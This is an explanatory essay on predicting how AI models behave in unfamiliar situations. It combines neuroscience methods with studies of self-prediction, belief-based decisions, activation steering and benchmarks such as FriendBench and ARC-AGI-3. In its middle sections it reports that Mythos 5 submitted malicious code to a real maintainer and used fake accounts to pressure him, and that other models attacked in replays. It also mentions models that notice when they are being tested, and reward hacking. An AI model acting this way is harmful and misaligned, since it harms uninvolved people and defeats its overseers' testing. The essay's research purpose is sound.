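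The content of the training examples can affect how well good behaviour generalises to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training on the reasons for good behaviour generalised better. For example, when the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero.

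The advice also differed from the test in that the user faced the dilemma instead of the model, so we can't be sure that the reasons made the difference. The result for the test-like cases is easier to interpret. A good score on a test is weak evidence about a model's behaviour elsewhere if the developer has trained the model on cases that resemble the test.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

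Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than building a situation and watching what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether the answers are useful for predicting behaviour. They studied six smaller models and three frontier models, running each frontier model with and without written reasoning. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and giving in to users.

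Each evaluation has many conditions. In the test of whether the model gives in to users, each condition is an academic subject. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates. The table shows how well different predictions tracked the measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations.

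| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's behaviour in similar scenarios written by another AI | 0.14 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
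| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The model's forecast of its own behaviour was more accurate than a sample of its behaviour in similar scenarios only when it had seen the exact questions, and even then the forecast was poor. With only a description of the situation, its forecast was almost useless and the sample was slightly better. Even after seeing the questions, the model did no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. Other models' forecasts about themselves fitted its behaviour better than its own did. Models seem to describe themselves using a rough idea of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from their training text.

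Models also described themselves favourably. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. One of the smaller models, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted that it would never give in to a user on any subject. The frontier models did not predict their own behaviour significantly better than the smaller models did, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

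The weak result for sampling is more worrying for testers. The AI that wrote the scenarios had read a description of the real evaluation, but the tested model's behaviour in those scenarios did little to predict its behaviour in the evaluation. Letting the scenario-writing AI see the real questions didn't help. Two situations can fit the same description and still differ in whatever affects the model's choice.

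The one exception was an evaluation of agents with opportunities for serious misconduct, such as blackmail. Sampling reached a correlation of 0.56 there, compared with 0.19 for the model's forecast from a description. Blandfort and Pawar had not used this evaluation to tune their method. But 0.56 was the highest of nine correlations for sampling, and the lowest was −0.15, for reward hacking.

These correlations concern which conditions produce more of a behaviour, not how common it is overall. A sample might correctly show that a model gives in to about a fifth of users without indicating in which subjects it does so. The overall rate may matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but one deciding where to add safeguards needs to know how the rate varies between conditions.

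Other models' behaviour was the best predictor on average, but its success varied widely between evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with this formula:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.8)², or 44 per cent. The measured share was about 4 per cent for knowledge questions, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. It was about 10 per cent for reward hacking and about 97 per cent in tests of whether customer-service agents follow company policy. A tester could therefore learn something about a new model's knowledge from existing models, but would have to test its handling of company policy directly.

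Training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its forecasts of what it will do, but the training also changes that behaviour, so the forecasts may fit an earlier version of the model. The improvement also did not transfer broadly to other evaluations.

### Predicting decisions from beliefs

A model's statements about the world are much better evidence about its behaviour than its statements about itself. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases from each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

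For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the strength of the model's belief, could explain all 16 answers. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

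The decisions came in three framings. One told the model to act if the probability exceeded a threshold, another gave the costs of the two kinds of error, and a third offered a bet. A threshold of one third, a missed case that costs twice as much as a false alarm, and a bet that wins two points or loses one all call for the same decision from someone who simply maximises the expected result. To predict across framings, the researchers used one formula for all three:

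logit(chance of acting) = α + β × (logit(belief) − logit(threshold))

The logit of p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The number α is the model's general leaning towards action, and β is how sharply it responds to the difference between belief and threshold. If α is 0, β is 2 and the threshold is one third, a model with a belief of 0.5 acts 80 per cent of the time, and one with a belief of 0.2 acts 20 per cent of the time.

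Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β on two framings and tested the formula on the third, then did the same with domains. In the hardest test, both the framing and the domain were new. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 in all the tests. Weaker models were much less predictable, partly because the framing affected their decisions. Many needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet.

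This is the strongest result for transfer in any of these studies, but the prediction was also the easiest. The researchers needed the model's other answers about a new patient to estimate its belief about that patient, so they were predicting only what it would do given that belief. The prompts usually stated the decision rule, so a model that followed instructions well would be easy to predict. Even if a model's stated belief that a patient is ill predicts its screening decision well, its promise never to mislead that patient might not predict its behaviour at all.

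Even a model's belief about a single case varies between runs. For two of the models, the researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. A belief measured in one conversation is therefore only a partial guide to what the same model will do in another.

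### Forecasting from a single run

A reasoning model writes a long record of how it reached an answer, but the record may omit things that influenced it. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a program to find information in the record that an ordinary reader would miss. The program starts as a copy of the model it studies, mainly OLMo-3-7B-Think. It reads one prompt, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and makes one of two forecasts.

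The two forecasts are how often the model would give the same answer if it ran again and how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. If the model gives a particular answer in all ten runs, but in only three of ten after the researchers delete a sentence, that sentence scores 0.7. To get the correct values for training, the researchers ran the model ten times on each version of a prompt.

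On new examples from the datasets used in training, the rank correlation between the program's forecasts and the correct values was 0.72 for the parts of the prompt and 0.57 for repeated answers. The program did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same records but no special training. It also did better than both on numerical claims after training only on other kinds of factual claim.

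New datasets were harder. Levy and colleagues trained the program on two of three datasets (factual claims, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems) and tested it on the third. For the parts of the prompt, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 across the datasets. For repeated answers, it was 0.24 on factual claims, 0.12 on word problems and practically zero on logic puzzles. All six correlations rose after a short period of further training on the third dataset, which was then no longer new to the program. The correlation for repeated answers on logic puzzles rose to 0.44.

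Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how well the method works on tasks very unlike those in training. It also needs one complete run on each case, so it can't be used to predict what a model will do before that run. It could still help during use. For example, a company could send a case to a person if the program forecasts that the model would probably change its answer on a second run.

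### How new were the situations?

In most of these studies, the predictor already had access to some of the model's behaviour in the new situation. Levy and colleagues had a full run, and Smolin and Wilder had the model's other answers about the case. The best predictor Hunter and colleagues found needed other models that had already been through the same training, but not the model's own behaviour.

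ADeLe's test on new benchmarks was stricter, because the predictor used only a description of each question and the model's record on other benchmarks. This is the closest test of ability to a truly unfamiliar situation, and the method still ranked questions fairly well. The closest test of propensity is the evaluation of serious misconduct in *Strangers to Themselves*, in which agents acted over several steps and the predictions used no measurements of their behaviour in that setting. Kutasov and colleagues' separate audits were also demanding, but they tested whether good behaviour had carried over, not whether anyone could predict it.

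The material in these studies was new to the predictor but may have been familiar to the model. Most of it came from published benchmarks, which a model may have met in training or may recognise as tests. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how unusual each question was, but its ratings could only be guesses about what other models had seen. Levy and colleagues chose OLMo-3 partly because its developers have published its training data, so they could build tests from material that the model had not trained on. However, they used ordinary reasoning problems, so the tests were new examples of a familiar kind of task.

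Even the two strictest tests required someone to describe the new situation beforehand, so neither method can predict what a model will do in a situation that nobody has described. GPT-4o had to read each question to rate the demands it made, and an AI had to read a description of the misconduct evaluation to write similar scenarios.

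## What changes when the subject can be copied, re-run, retrained and opened?

In the reward test that Pan and colleagues gave their monkeys, each image could be new to a monkey only once. A language model keeps nothing from a conversation once the tester clears its context, so the tester can repeat the same case a thousand times without earlier trials affecting the model's response.

Clearing the context doesn't change the weights, though. If the case was in the training data, the model encountered it before the test, and no reset can make it new again.

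Using copies also removes the differences between subjects that animal researchers can't avoid. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* notes that different animals may solve the same task with different strategies, and that laboratories struggle to reproduce each other's results even with the same equipment and training procedure. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have all learned the same strategies.

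A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, shows why repeated first encounters matter. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, while also having access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have a 79 per cent chance of missing the behaviour, and one who ran it ten times would have a 10 per cent chance.

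### Replaying the incident with details changed

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas". The researchers wanted to know whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the study, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes the method.

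Long tasks fill a model's context, so the software around an agent often replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real.

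They restarted the model from the edited summary 225 times, 25 times for each even number of clarifications from zero to 16. They chose which clarifications to include at random. Another AI model invented the replies from websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet. A run counted as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, or tried or prepared to. In separate trials, they gave the model the same summaries but asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

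Once the researchers had added about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with 16 clarifications, and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. As they noted, any rate above zero is concerning, but the fall from 25 runs to 3 is also the largest effect in the experiment. The explicit prohibition changed the behaviour far more than facts from which the model could have worked it out. With 25 runs, the true rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

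In the same replays with ten other models, 42 per cent of the 2,250 runs continued the attack. Models that stopped usually didn't undo what the original agent had already done to the maintainer. In the main comparison of seven models, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It also mentioned more often that it might be in an alignment test, so the researchers can't be sure that it would behave as well elsewhere.

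When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. For some of the other models, the size of the gap therefore depends on which of these two similar questions we use to measure the model's opinion.

Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated beliefs predicted its decisions well, which seems to conflict with these results. However, their prompts were short and usually gave the rule for turning a belief into a decision. Mythos 5 was in the middle of a long task and already following a plan, and nothing in the task prompted it to consider who would be harmed. A direct question does prompt the model to consider this, so the answer may show what it can work out when asked but tell us much less about what it takes into account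 while working.

The researchers also went back to the 25 runs with 16 clarifications and asked about the maintainer after every turn. The further Mythos 5 had got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Nobody could do this with a person, because answering once would affect everything the person did afterwards. These runs had already finished, so the questions could not affect them.

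These replays start from a rewritten summary and use an AI model in place of the internet, so they are not strict reruns. The researchers added the clarifications in random combinations, so the results show the effect of adding more of them, but not which one changed the answers. To find that out, they would have to add them one at a time.

### Retraining without an experience

Replays can show which details of a situation affect a model's behaviour, but not how the model came to respond to them that way. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task, but they could not test this because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspected cause and replay the incident.

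Biologists can do something similar by raising an animal without a certain experience, but they can't remove an experience the animal has already had. With a model, the comparison can be exact, as it was when Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of their training text.

An experience is harder to remove from ordinary training data. The same information may appear in thousands of documents in different words, and a filter that finds half of them may have little effect. Removing text also shortens the training, so a fair comparison needs neutral text in its place. Later training may also restore the missing ability. UK AISI studied open-weight protein models and found that leaving selected data out of pre-training was an effective and selective safeguard, but that further fine-tuning might undo it.

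The experiment is usually too expensive to run on the largest models. One training run takes an enormous amount of computing, and researchers would need more than one pair of runs to rule out a chance difference. They can use a smaller model, but Sobotka and colleagues found that models of different sizes generalised differently from the same facts. They can also resume training from a checkpoint, which takes much less computing, but everything the model learned before that checkpoint stays in the weights. If the suspected experience came early, they would have to start from an earlier checkpoint and would save less.

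### Predicting generalisation from internal activity

Anyone who has a model's weights can record all of its internal activity while it works, but it is hard to know what to look for. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2026) derives a formula that predicts one kind of generalisation from four measurable features of neural activity. The formula applies to both brains and artificial networks.

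The theory treats the activity of many neurons as a point in space, with one coordinate for each neuron. A small heart on the left of a screen produces one point, and a large circle on the right produces another. Latent variables are the properties that vary between pictures, such as shape, size and position. A task divides the pictures into two groups by these variables, such as large and small, or hearts and circles.

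Now imagine one further neuron that receives all this activity and has to learn a task from p labelled pictures. If both groups have the same number of pictures, it calculates the average activity for each group and assigns a new picture to the group whose average its activity resembles more. Wakhloo and colleagues call this a linear readout. Its average error over all possible tasks is:

E = (1/π) × arctan √( π / (2p·c²·D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

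An error of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A higher value of any of these four measures lowers the error:

- **Correlation (c)** is how closely the activity of individual neurons follows the latent variables.
- **Dimension (D)** is the effective number of independent directions in which the activity varies.
- **Signal-signal factorisation (f)** is high when different variables, such as size and position, change the activity in separate directions and by similar amounts.
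- **Signal-noise factorisation (s)** is high when irrelevant variation stays out of those directions.

The number of examples, p, appears only in the term with c and D. That term shrinks as examples accumulate, while the terms with f and s set a minimum error that no amount of practice can remove. In an invented case, c is 0.05, D is 10, f is 0.8 and s is 4:

| Neural activity | Error after 10 examples | Error after 1,000 examples |
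|---|---|---|
| As described | 38.3% | 20.5% |
| With four times the dimension | 30.7% | 19.8% |
| With no noise in the signal directions | 38.1% | 16.2% |

Spreading the activity over more dimensions helps a beginner but makes almost no difference after long practice. Removing noise from the directions that carry the signal makes almost no difference to a beginner but helps after long practice.

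Because the correlation c is squared, halving it and quadrupling the dimension cancel out exactly. John (2026) points out in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* that two very different patterns of activity can therefore generalise equally well. Unlike a test score, the four measures can show why each pattern succeeds.

Wakhloo and colleagues also worked out which pattern of activity is best at each stage of learning. Early on, activity should concentrate on the most informative variables, which means high correlation and low dimension. With more examples, it should also represent the less informative ones, so dimension rises and correlation falls.

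### Networks, monkeys and rats

The formula's predictions closely matched the measured errors of small artificial networks trained for many tasks at once. A harder case was an image network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body, such as a paw or the tip of the tail. The predictions for this network were slightly off, but they accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation in its actual error.

Wakhloo and colleagues applied the formula to existing recordings from two macaques that had looked at pictures of 64 objects in varying sizes, positions and angles. It accurately predicted how well a linear readout could use the activity in two visual areas. The readout did better with the later area, the inferior temporal cortex, where irrelevant variation overlapped much less with the directions that carried the signal.

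The claims about learning were tested on data from rats. Eight rats learned over eight sessions to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze while electrodes recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. As the rats made fewer mistakes, their position and velocity could be decoded more accurately from the recordings. From the fourth session on, dimension rose and correlation fell, as the theory predicts.

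Before the fourth session, both measures moved the other way. Wakhloo and colleagues explain that the theory describes the best possible activity, and that the rats' early activity was probably far from it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone defines "close to the best" in advance. A narrower prediction held up better. In an earlier version of the paper, without the rat data, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) predicted that the task-related part of the activity would grow in dimension with learning. It did so in both brain areas, including in the early sessions when total dimension was falling.

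The formula covers generalisation only to new pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Wakhloo and colleagues leave test material with different statistics to future work, and they don't know which measures matter for readouts more complex than a linear one. The formula also describes the error of an imaginary neuron, not the rat's. To use it, a researcher has to know the latent variables. These are easy to list for a picture of a chair, but nobody has listed them for the situation in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer.

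### Altering internal activity

To find out whether a model uses the information found in a recording, researchers have to intervene, as Oyama and colleagues did in macaques. Intervening is much simpler in a language model. A program changes some of the numbers in one layer while the model runs, and the researchers see what happens to the output. They can undo the change completely and repeat it on as many copies as they like.

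One common method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose 100 prompts describe the maintainer as a real person and another 100 describe the maintainer as a character in an exercise. Researchers subtract the layer's average activity for one set from its average for the other, which gives a direction in the layer's activity. They can then push the activity along that direction while the model runs, or remove the part that lies along it.

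Applying this to the replays could help explain the gap between answers and actions. If pushing the activity towards "real person" changed the model's answers but not its attacks, the model would probably be using that information to answer questions but not to act during the task. If both changed, the information would matter in both settings, and the model might simply not retrieve it during the task. Moving one entity's representation towards a different pair could similarly test whether models use the family tree that Sobotka and colleagues recovered.

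Such experiments need their own controls. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so a drop in attacks might only mean that the model can no longer write working code. Researchers therefore compare the result with that of pushes of the same size in random directions, and check that the model keeps its unrelated abilities. The two sets of prompts may also differ in ways the researchers did not intend, such as length or politeness, and the direction will then reflect those differences too. Rodriguez and colleagues had a related problem, because the parts of the models they altered mixed category with similarity.

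### Complete access to a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Their simulation gave them the wiring between all 3,510 transistors and the state of each one at every moment. They treated the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

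They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. These carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that some games happened to need. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might mistake some of them for transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*.

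Recording the chip's activity was no more informative. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the examples Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in setting it. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some matched real signals, such as the chip's clock, but this did not explain how the chip processes information. None of the methods came close to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic.

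The study is partly a warning against crude use of these methods. Jonas and Kording only started the games and could not play them, so the chip never did most of what it can do. They suggest that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. Because they regard the games as the chip's naturalistic behaviour, this is a strong argument for simple, isolated tasks. Language models are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can give them almost any input, from a full day's work to a single sentence with one word changed.

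Jonas and Kording could already predict the chip's behaviour perfectly by running their simulation, though they did not get an explanation. Likewise, when a tester can reproduce a situation, running a language model in it many times predicts the model's behaviour more reliably than any theory of its internal activity. An explanation becomes valuable for situations that nobody has thought of or can safely build.

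### What testers can't reset or open

Most of the leading models are available only through their developers' services. An outsider can rerun prompts and change details in them, but can't record or alter the model's internal activity, or retrain it with some of its training data removed. For the replays, UK AISI had access to the models' full written reasoning and ran the models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which ordinary users can't do. Only a small number of people at UK AISI and Anthropic could see the unredacted transcripts, so most researchers could not repeat the replays exactly.

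A developer can also change a model or its standing instructions without changing the product's name. Results may then differ from last month's because of an unannounced update rather than anything the tester varied. Downloaded weights don't change, but only some developers publish them, and those who do often keep the training data private.

Agents are harder to re-run because part of their state is outside the model. They keep notes, create accounts and send messages, and people respond. Clearing the context of Mythos 5 would not have removed its fake accounts or made the maintainer forget the malicious code. A simulated world is easy to reset, but some models notice that it is simulated. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results because it recognised the simulation so often that they did not trust its behaviour there.

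### Which neuroscience methods still help?

Many methods in brain imaging exist because the measurements are poor. A researcher who reads a model's activity directly does not have to correct for delayed blood response, head movement or scanner drift. Nor do they need a noise ceiling, because the same text produces the same activity each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Encoding models also lose much of their purpose. TRIBE v2 is useful because scanning people is slow and expensive, whereas running a language model on a new sentence takes seconds and gives its exact activity.

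Studying behaviour still requires reruns. Computational controls matter less when researchers can change the input. Toneva and colleagues worked with a fixed chapter, so they had to subtract the meanings of single words, whereas the UK AISI researchers could rewrite the summary. The controls are still useful for large collections of real conversations, where many things vary together and replaying every variation would be impractical.

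Precise recordings are as easy to misread as noisy ones. A pattern in a model's activity may reflect sentence length or the topic of a passage, which explained most of the apparent match between GPT2-XL and the brain. Researchers therefore still need to test their interpretations on separate passages and compare them with simple alternatives. They also need ways to distinguish strategies that produce the same performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* does this for monkeys by comparing the geometry of activity in the prefrontal cortex, and a similar comparison might distinguish a model that has learned a rule from one that has memorised the examples.

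Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. This is easier with AI models than with brains, because researchers can choose what a small model learns. Sobotka and colleagues looked for a family tree in their models' activity, and could check their method against the correct tree because they had designed it.

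## What would a lifelike, repeated test of an AI model look like?

UK AISI's replays all concerned one incident, but testing how a model handles unfamiliar situations in general requires many different situations. Several research groups have recently built tests with one or two of the elements that Herholz and colleagues wanted to combine: lifelike material for several senses, a lot of data per subject, and predictive models with computational controls.

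### The nearest existing tests

The most lifelike of these tests is about social settings. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) took 20-second clips from 96 unscripted conversations and asked whether the two people already knew each other. Half of the pairs did. Every pair discussed the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic provided few clues. About 90 people judged each of three versions: a transcript, the sound alone, and the video with sound. The researchers also tested 26 models, five of them on video.

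| Correct answers | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of the people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Girard and colleagues conclude that people gain from seeing the pair as well as hearing them, while the strongest models don't. But with 96 clips, a score of 66.7 per cent could be off by about nine points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain in the models.

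The best video model correctly identified 91.7 per cent of the pairs of strangers but only 41.7 per cent of the pairs who knew each other, because it called three-quarters of all pairs strangers. People used the two answers about equally. A test with dangerous animals would have the same problem, since a model could respond correctly to every dangerous animal by avoiding all animals.

*FriendBench* lacks deep sampling and predictive modelling. Each model judged 96 clips under a single prompt, and the researchers did not try to predict its answers to new clips. The models also had to give verdicts but did not have to act on them.

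Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did more to ensure novelty and repetition in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Eleven models played each game in three trials of five or ten rounds. They could learn from earlier rounds within a trial but started each trial with no memory of the game. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between rounds while the rule stayed the same, so the models had to apply what they had learned to new cases.

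Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score of the models, at 80.1, and the top human result was 84.3. The researchers chose the top human players by their peak scores, which favours the humans in this comparison. Averaged over all rounds, Claude was ahead by 61.0 to 53.5. The benchmark's material is not lifelike, because the games are entirely text, and the benchmark measures learning but does not try to predict it.

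*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular phone and computer games. Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models played every game three times, and the game paused while they chose their moves. The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the median human score. Annotators had rated how heavily each game relies on each of seven abilities, and the models did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. Such ratings could be used to make predictions like those Zhou and colleagues made with ADeLe, but Ying and colleagues used them only to explain the scores. The test also lacks deep sampling, since three two-minute runs provide little data on each game, and the games' moving pictures don't much resemble ordinary life.

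The 8.5 per cent figure is probably out of date, because the seven models are from 2025 and progress on similar tests has been very fast. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar, game-like worlds whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent.

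ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent when the software carried forward only the notes the model saved. At the same reasoning setting, the score was 98.6 per cent when the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Testers should therefore decide which software to use before testing.

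### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration, and its animals and results are invented. It returns to the problem of how to act towards an unknown animal. The model steers a small robot that leads visitors round a wildlife park. It receives short videos with sound from the robot's camera and sends back movement commands. Visitors want a close view, so the model has a reason to steer the robot towards the animals.

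Each conversation begins with three films about one invented kind of animal, such as the "tollock". The three tollocks differ in size and coat, but they all walk the same way and make the same call. In the dangerous version, each tollock attacks a person who comes near, while in the harmless version each lets the person stroke it. A fourth film then shows a new tollock, and the model has to choose whether to approach it or lead the visitors away.

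The setting of the fourth film also varies. In the safe setting, the animal is standing in an open pen at a petting farm. In the dangerous setting, it is guarding its young on a narrow path. The tester crosses the two versions of the category with the two settings, which gives four combinations. Different strategies lead to different choices:

| Strategy | No sign of danger | Only the category suggests danger | Only the setting suggests danger | Both suggest danger |
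|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the category | Approach | Avoid | Approach | Avoid |
| Follow the setting | Approach | Approach | Avoid | Avoid |
| Avoid any sign of danger | Approach | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Avoid all animals | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |

When the category and the setting agree, the first three strategies lead to the same choices. Only the conflict cases, in the two middle columns, can distinguish them. Some of these cases have no single right answer, since it is sensible to keep visitors away from a mother with young even if her kind is usually gentle. The test therefore mainly shows what the model relies on.

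Real models will probably mix these strategies. Suppose a model avoids the animal in 5, 45, 85 and 95 per cent of runs, in the order of the columns. A dangerous kind of animal raises avoidance by 40 percentage points in the safe setting and 10 in the dangerous one, an average of 25. A dangerous setting raises it by 80 points for a harmless kind and 50 for a dangerous one, an average of 65. This model relies mostly on the setting. In the conflict cases, it approaches the dangerous kind in the safe setting in 55 per cent of runs and avoids the harmless kind in the dangerous setting in 85 per cent, so it follows the setting 70 per cent of the time on average.

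The tester can teach two copies of the same model opposite facts about tollocks and then show both copies the same fourth film. If their choices differ reliably over many runs, the cause can't be that tollocks look frightening.

Further versions of the fourth film replace the sound, the picture, or both with a written description. The first three films stay complete, so the model has the same chance to learn about the animals. If the model's choices follow the category in the full film but not in the silent one, it must be recognising tollocks by their call. If removing the sound makes no difference, the model may be ignoring the sound, or the picture alone may be enough.

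In the last set of films, the model learns about two kinds of animal, one dangerous and one harmless. It then sees an animal of the harmless kind that has the coat and build of the dangerous kind. Only its walk and call distinguish it, so a single frame would mislead any viewer.

### Making the animals new

The tester has to define novelty before making the films. One way is to list features such as body plan, movement, call and habitat, and count how many differ from those of real animals. *AlienBench* (2026) reports how often invented creatures are unusual on each feature. For body symmetry, the rate was 15.7 per cent for creatures invented by people and between 21.3 and 59.3 per cent for those invented by ten AI models. A tester who lets a model design the animals may therefore get stranger ones than people would imagine. That would make the test less lifelike, so the settings, at least,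 should come from a sample of places where people meet animals.

An unfamiliar appearance may not be enough to test generalisation. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) calls for the structure of the environments and the goals to be new as well. In this design, some kinds of animal could break familiar rules of thumb, for example by baring their teeth when they are friendly. A model that relies on what it knows about dogs would avoid these animals, while one that has learned from the first three films would not.

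If the developer has published the training data, the tester can search it for similar animals. For other models, the best option is to make the films after the model's release and keep them private, much as Ying and colleagues keep 90 per cent of their games private. But a program that generates films was trained on footage of real animals and may reproduce them, so the tester should show the model the fourth film without the first three and ask what the animal is. If the model keeps naming the same real species, the tester should replace that kind of animal.

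People also need to check the films for defects. For *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used image generators to make pictures of invented objects and altered versions of them. They checked 100 of the more heavily altered pictures and found 18 per cent noisy or otherwise unsuitable. Films with matching sound can go wrong in more ways, such as a call that changes halfway through.

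### Predictions and controls

Before running the test, the tester writes down what each strategy predicts for every film. The tester can then make finer predictions with a statistical model. With 40 kinds of animal, for example, the tester could fit the statistical model to the results for 30 kinds and use it to predict the choices for the other ten. Its features would include the category and the setting. It would also include the animal's size, the loudness of its call and its resemblance to real predators as computational controls.

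All the films about one kind of animal form an item family. The tester has to hold out whole families, for the same reason that Feghhi and colleagues kept the sentences of a passage together.

A control for motion is especially important in films about danger. In *Beyond Behaviour* (2026), researchers showed robot-control models about 1,500 videos in which a hazard develops and causes harm. The models' internal activity became more unusual as the harm approached. This could be a response to the danger, but the picture also moves and changes most at that moment. When the researchers controlled for both kinds of visual change, the difference near the moment of harm shrank to about a third of its size. In the animal test, the harmless films therefore need as much sudden movement as the dangerous ones.

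The tester also has to know whether the model can recognise the animals. Padmanabhan and colleagues asked their models about categories that were present in a picture and ones that were absent, and gave credit only if a model was right about all five pictures of a category. Here, the tester would similarly ask the model which of several calls belongs to a tollock and whether there are young animals in the picture.

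Another control uses animals that clearly don't belong to the category. Tür and colleagues taught models a new name for an object and asked whether a second, altered object could share it. The kinds of change that mattered were mostly the same for five models and 30 people, but the models extended the names much further. When the researchers showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it still answered in 30 per cent of cases that both could have the same name. A model like this might call almost any animal a tollock, so it would seem to generalise well on a test that included only tollocks.

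### People and other models

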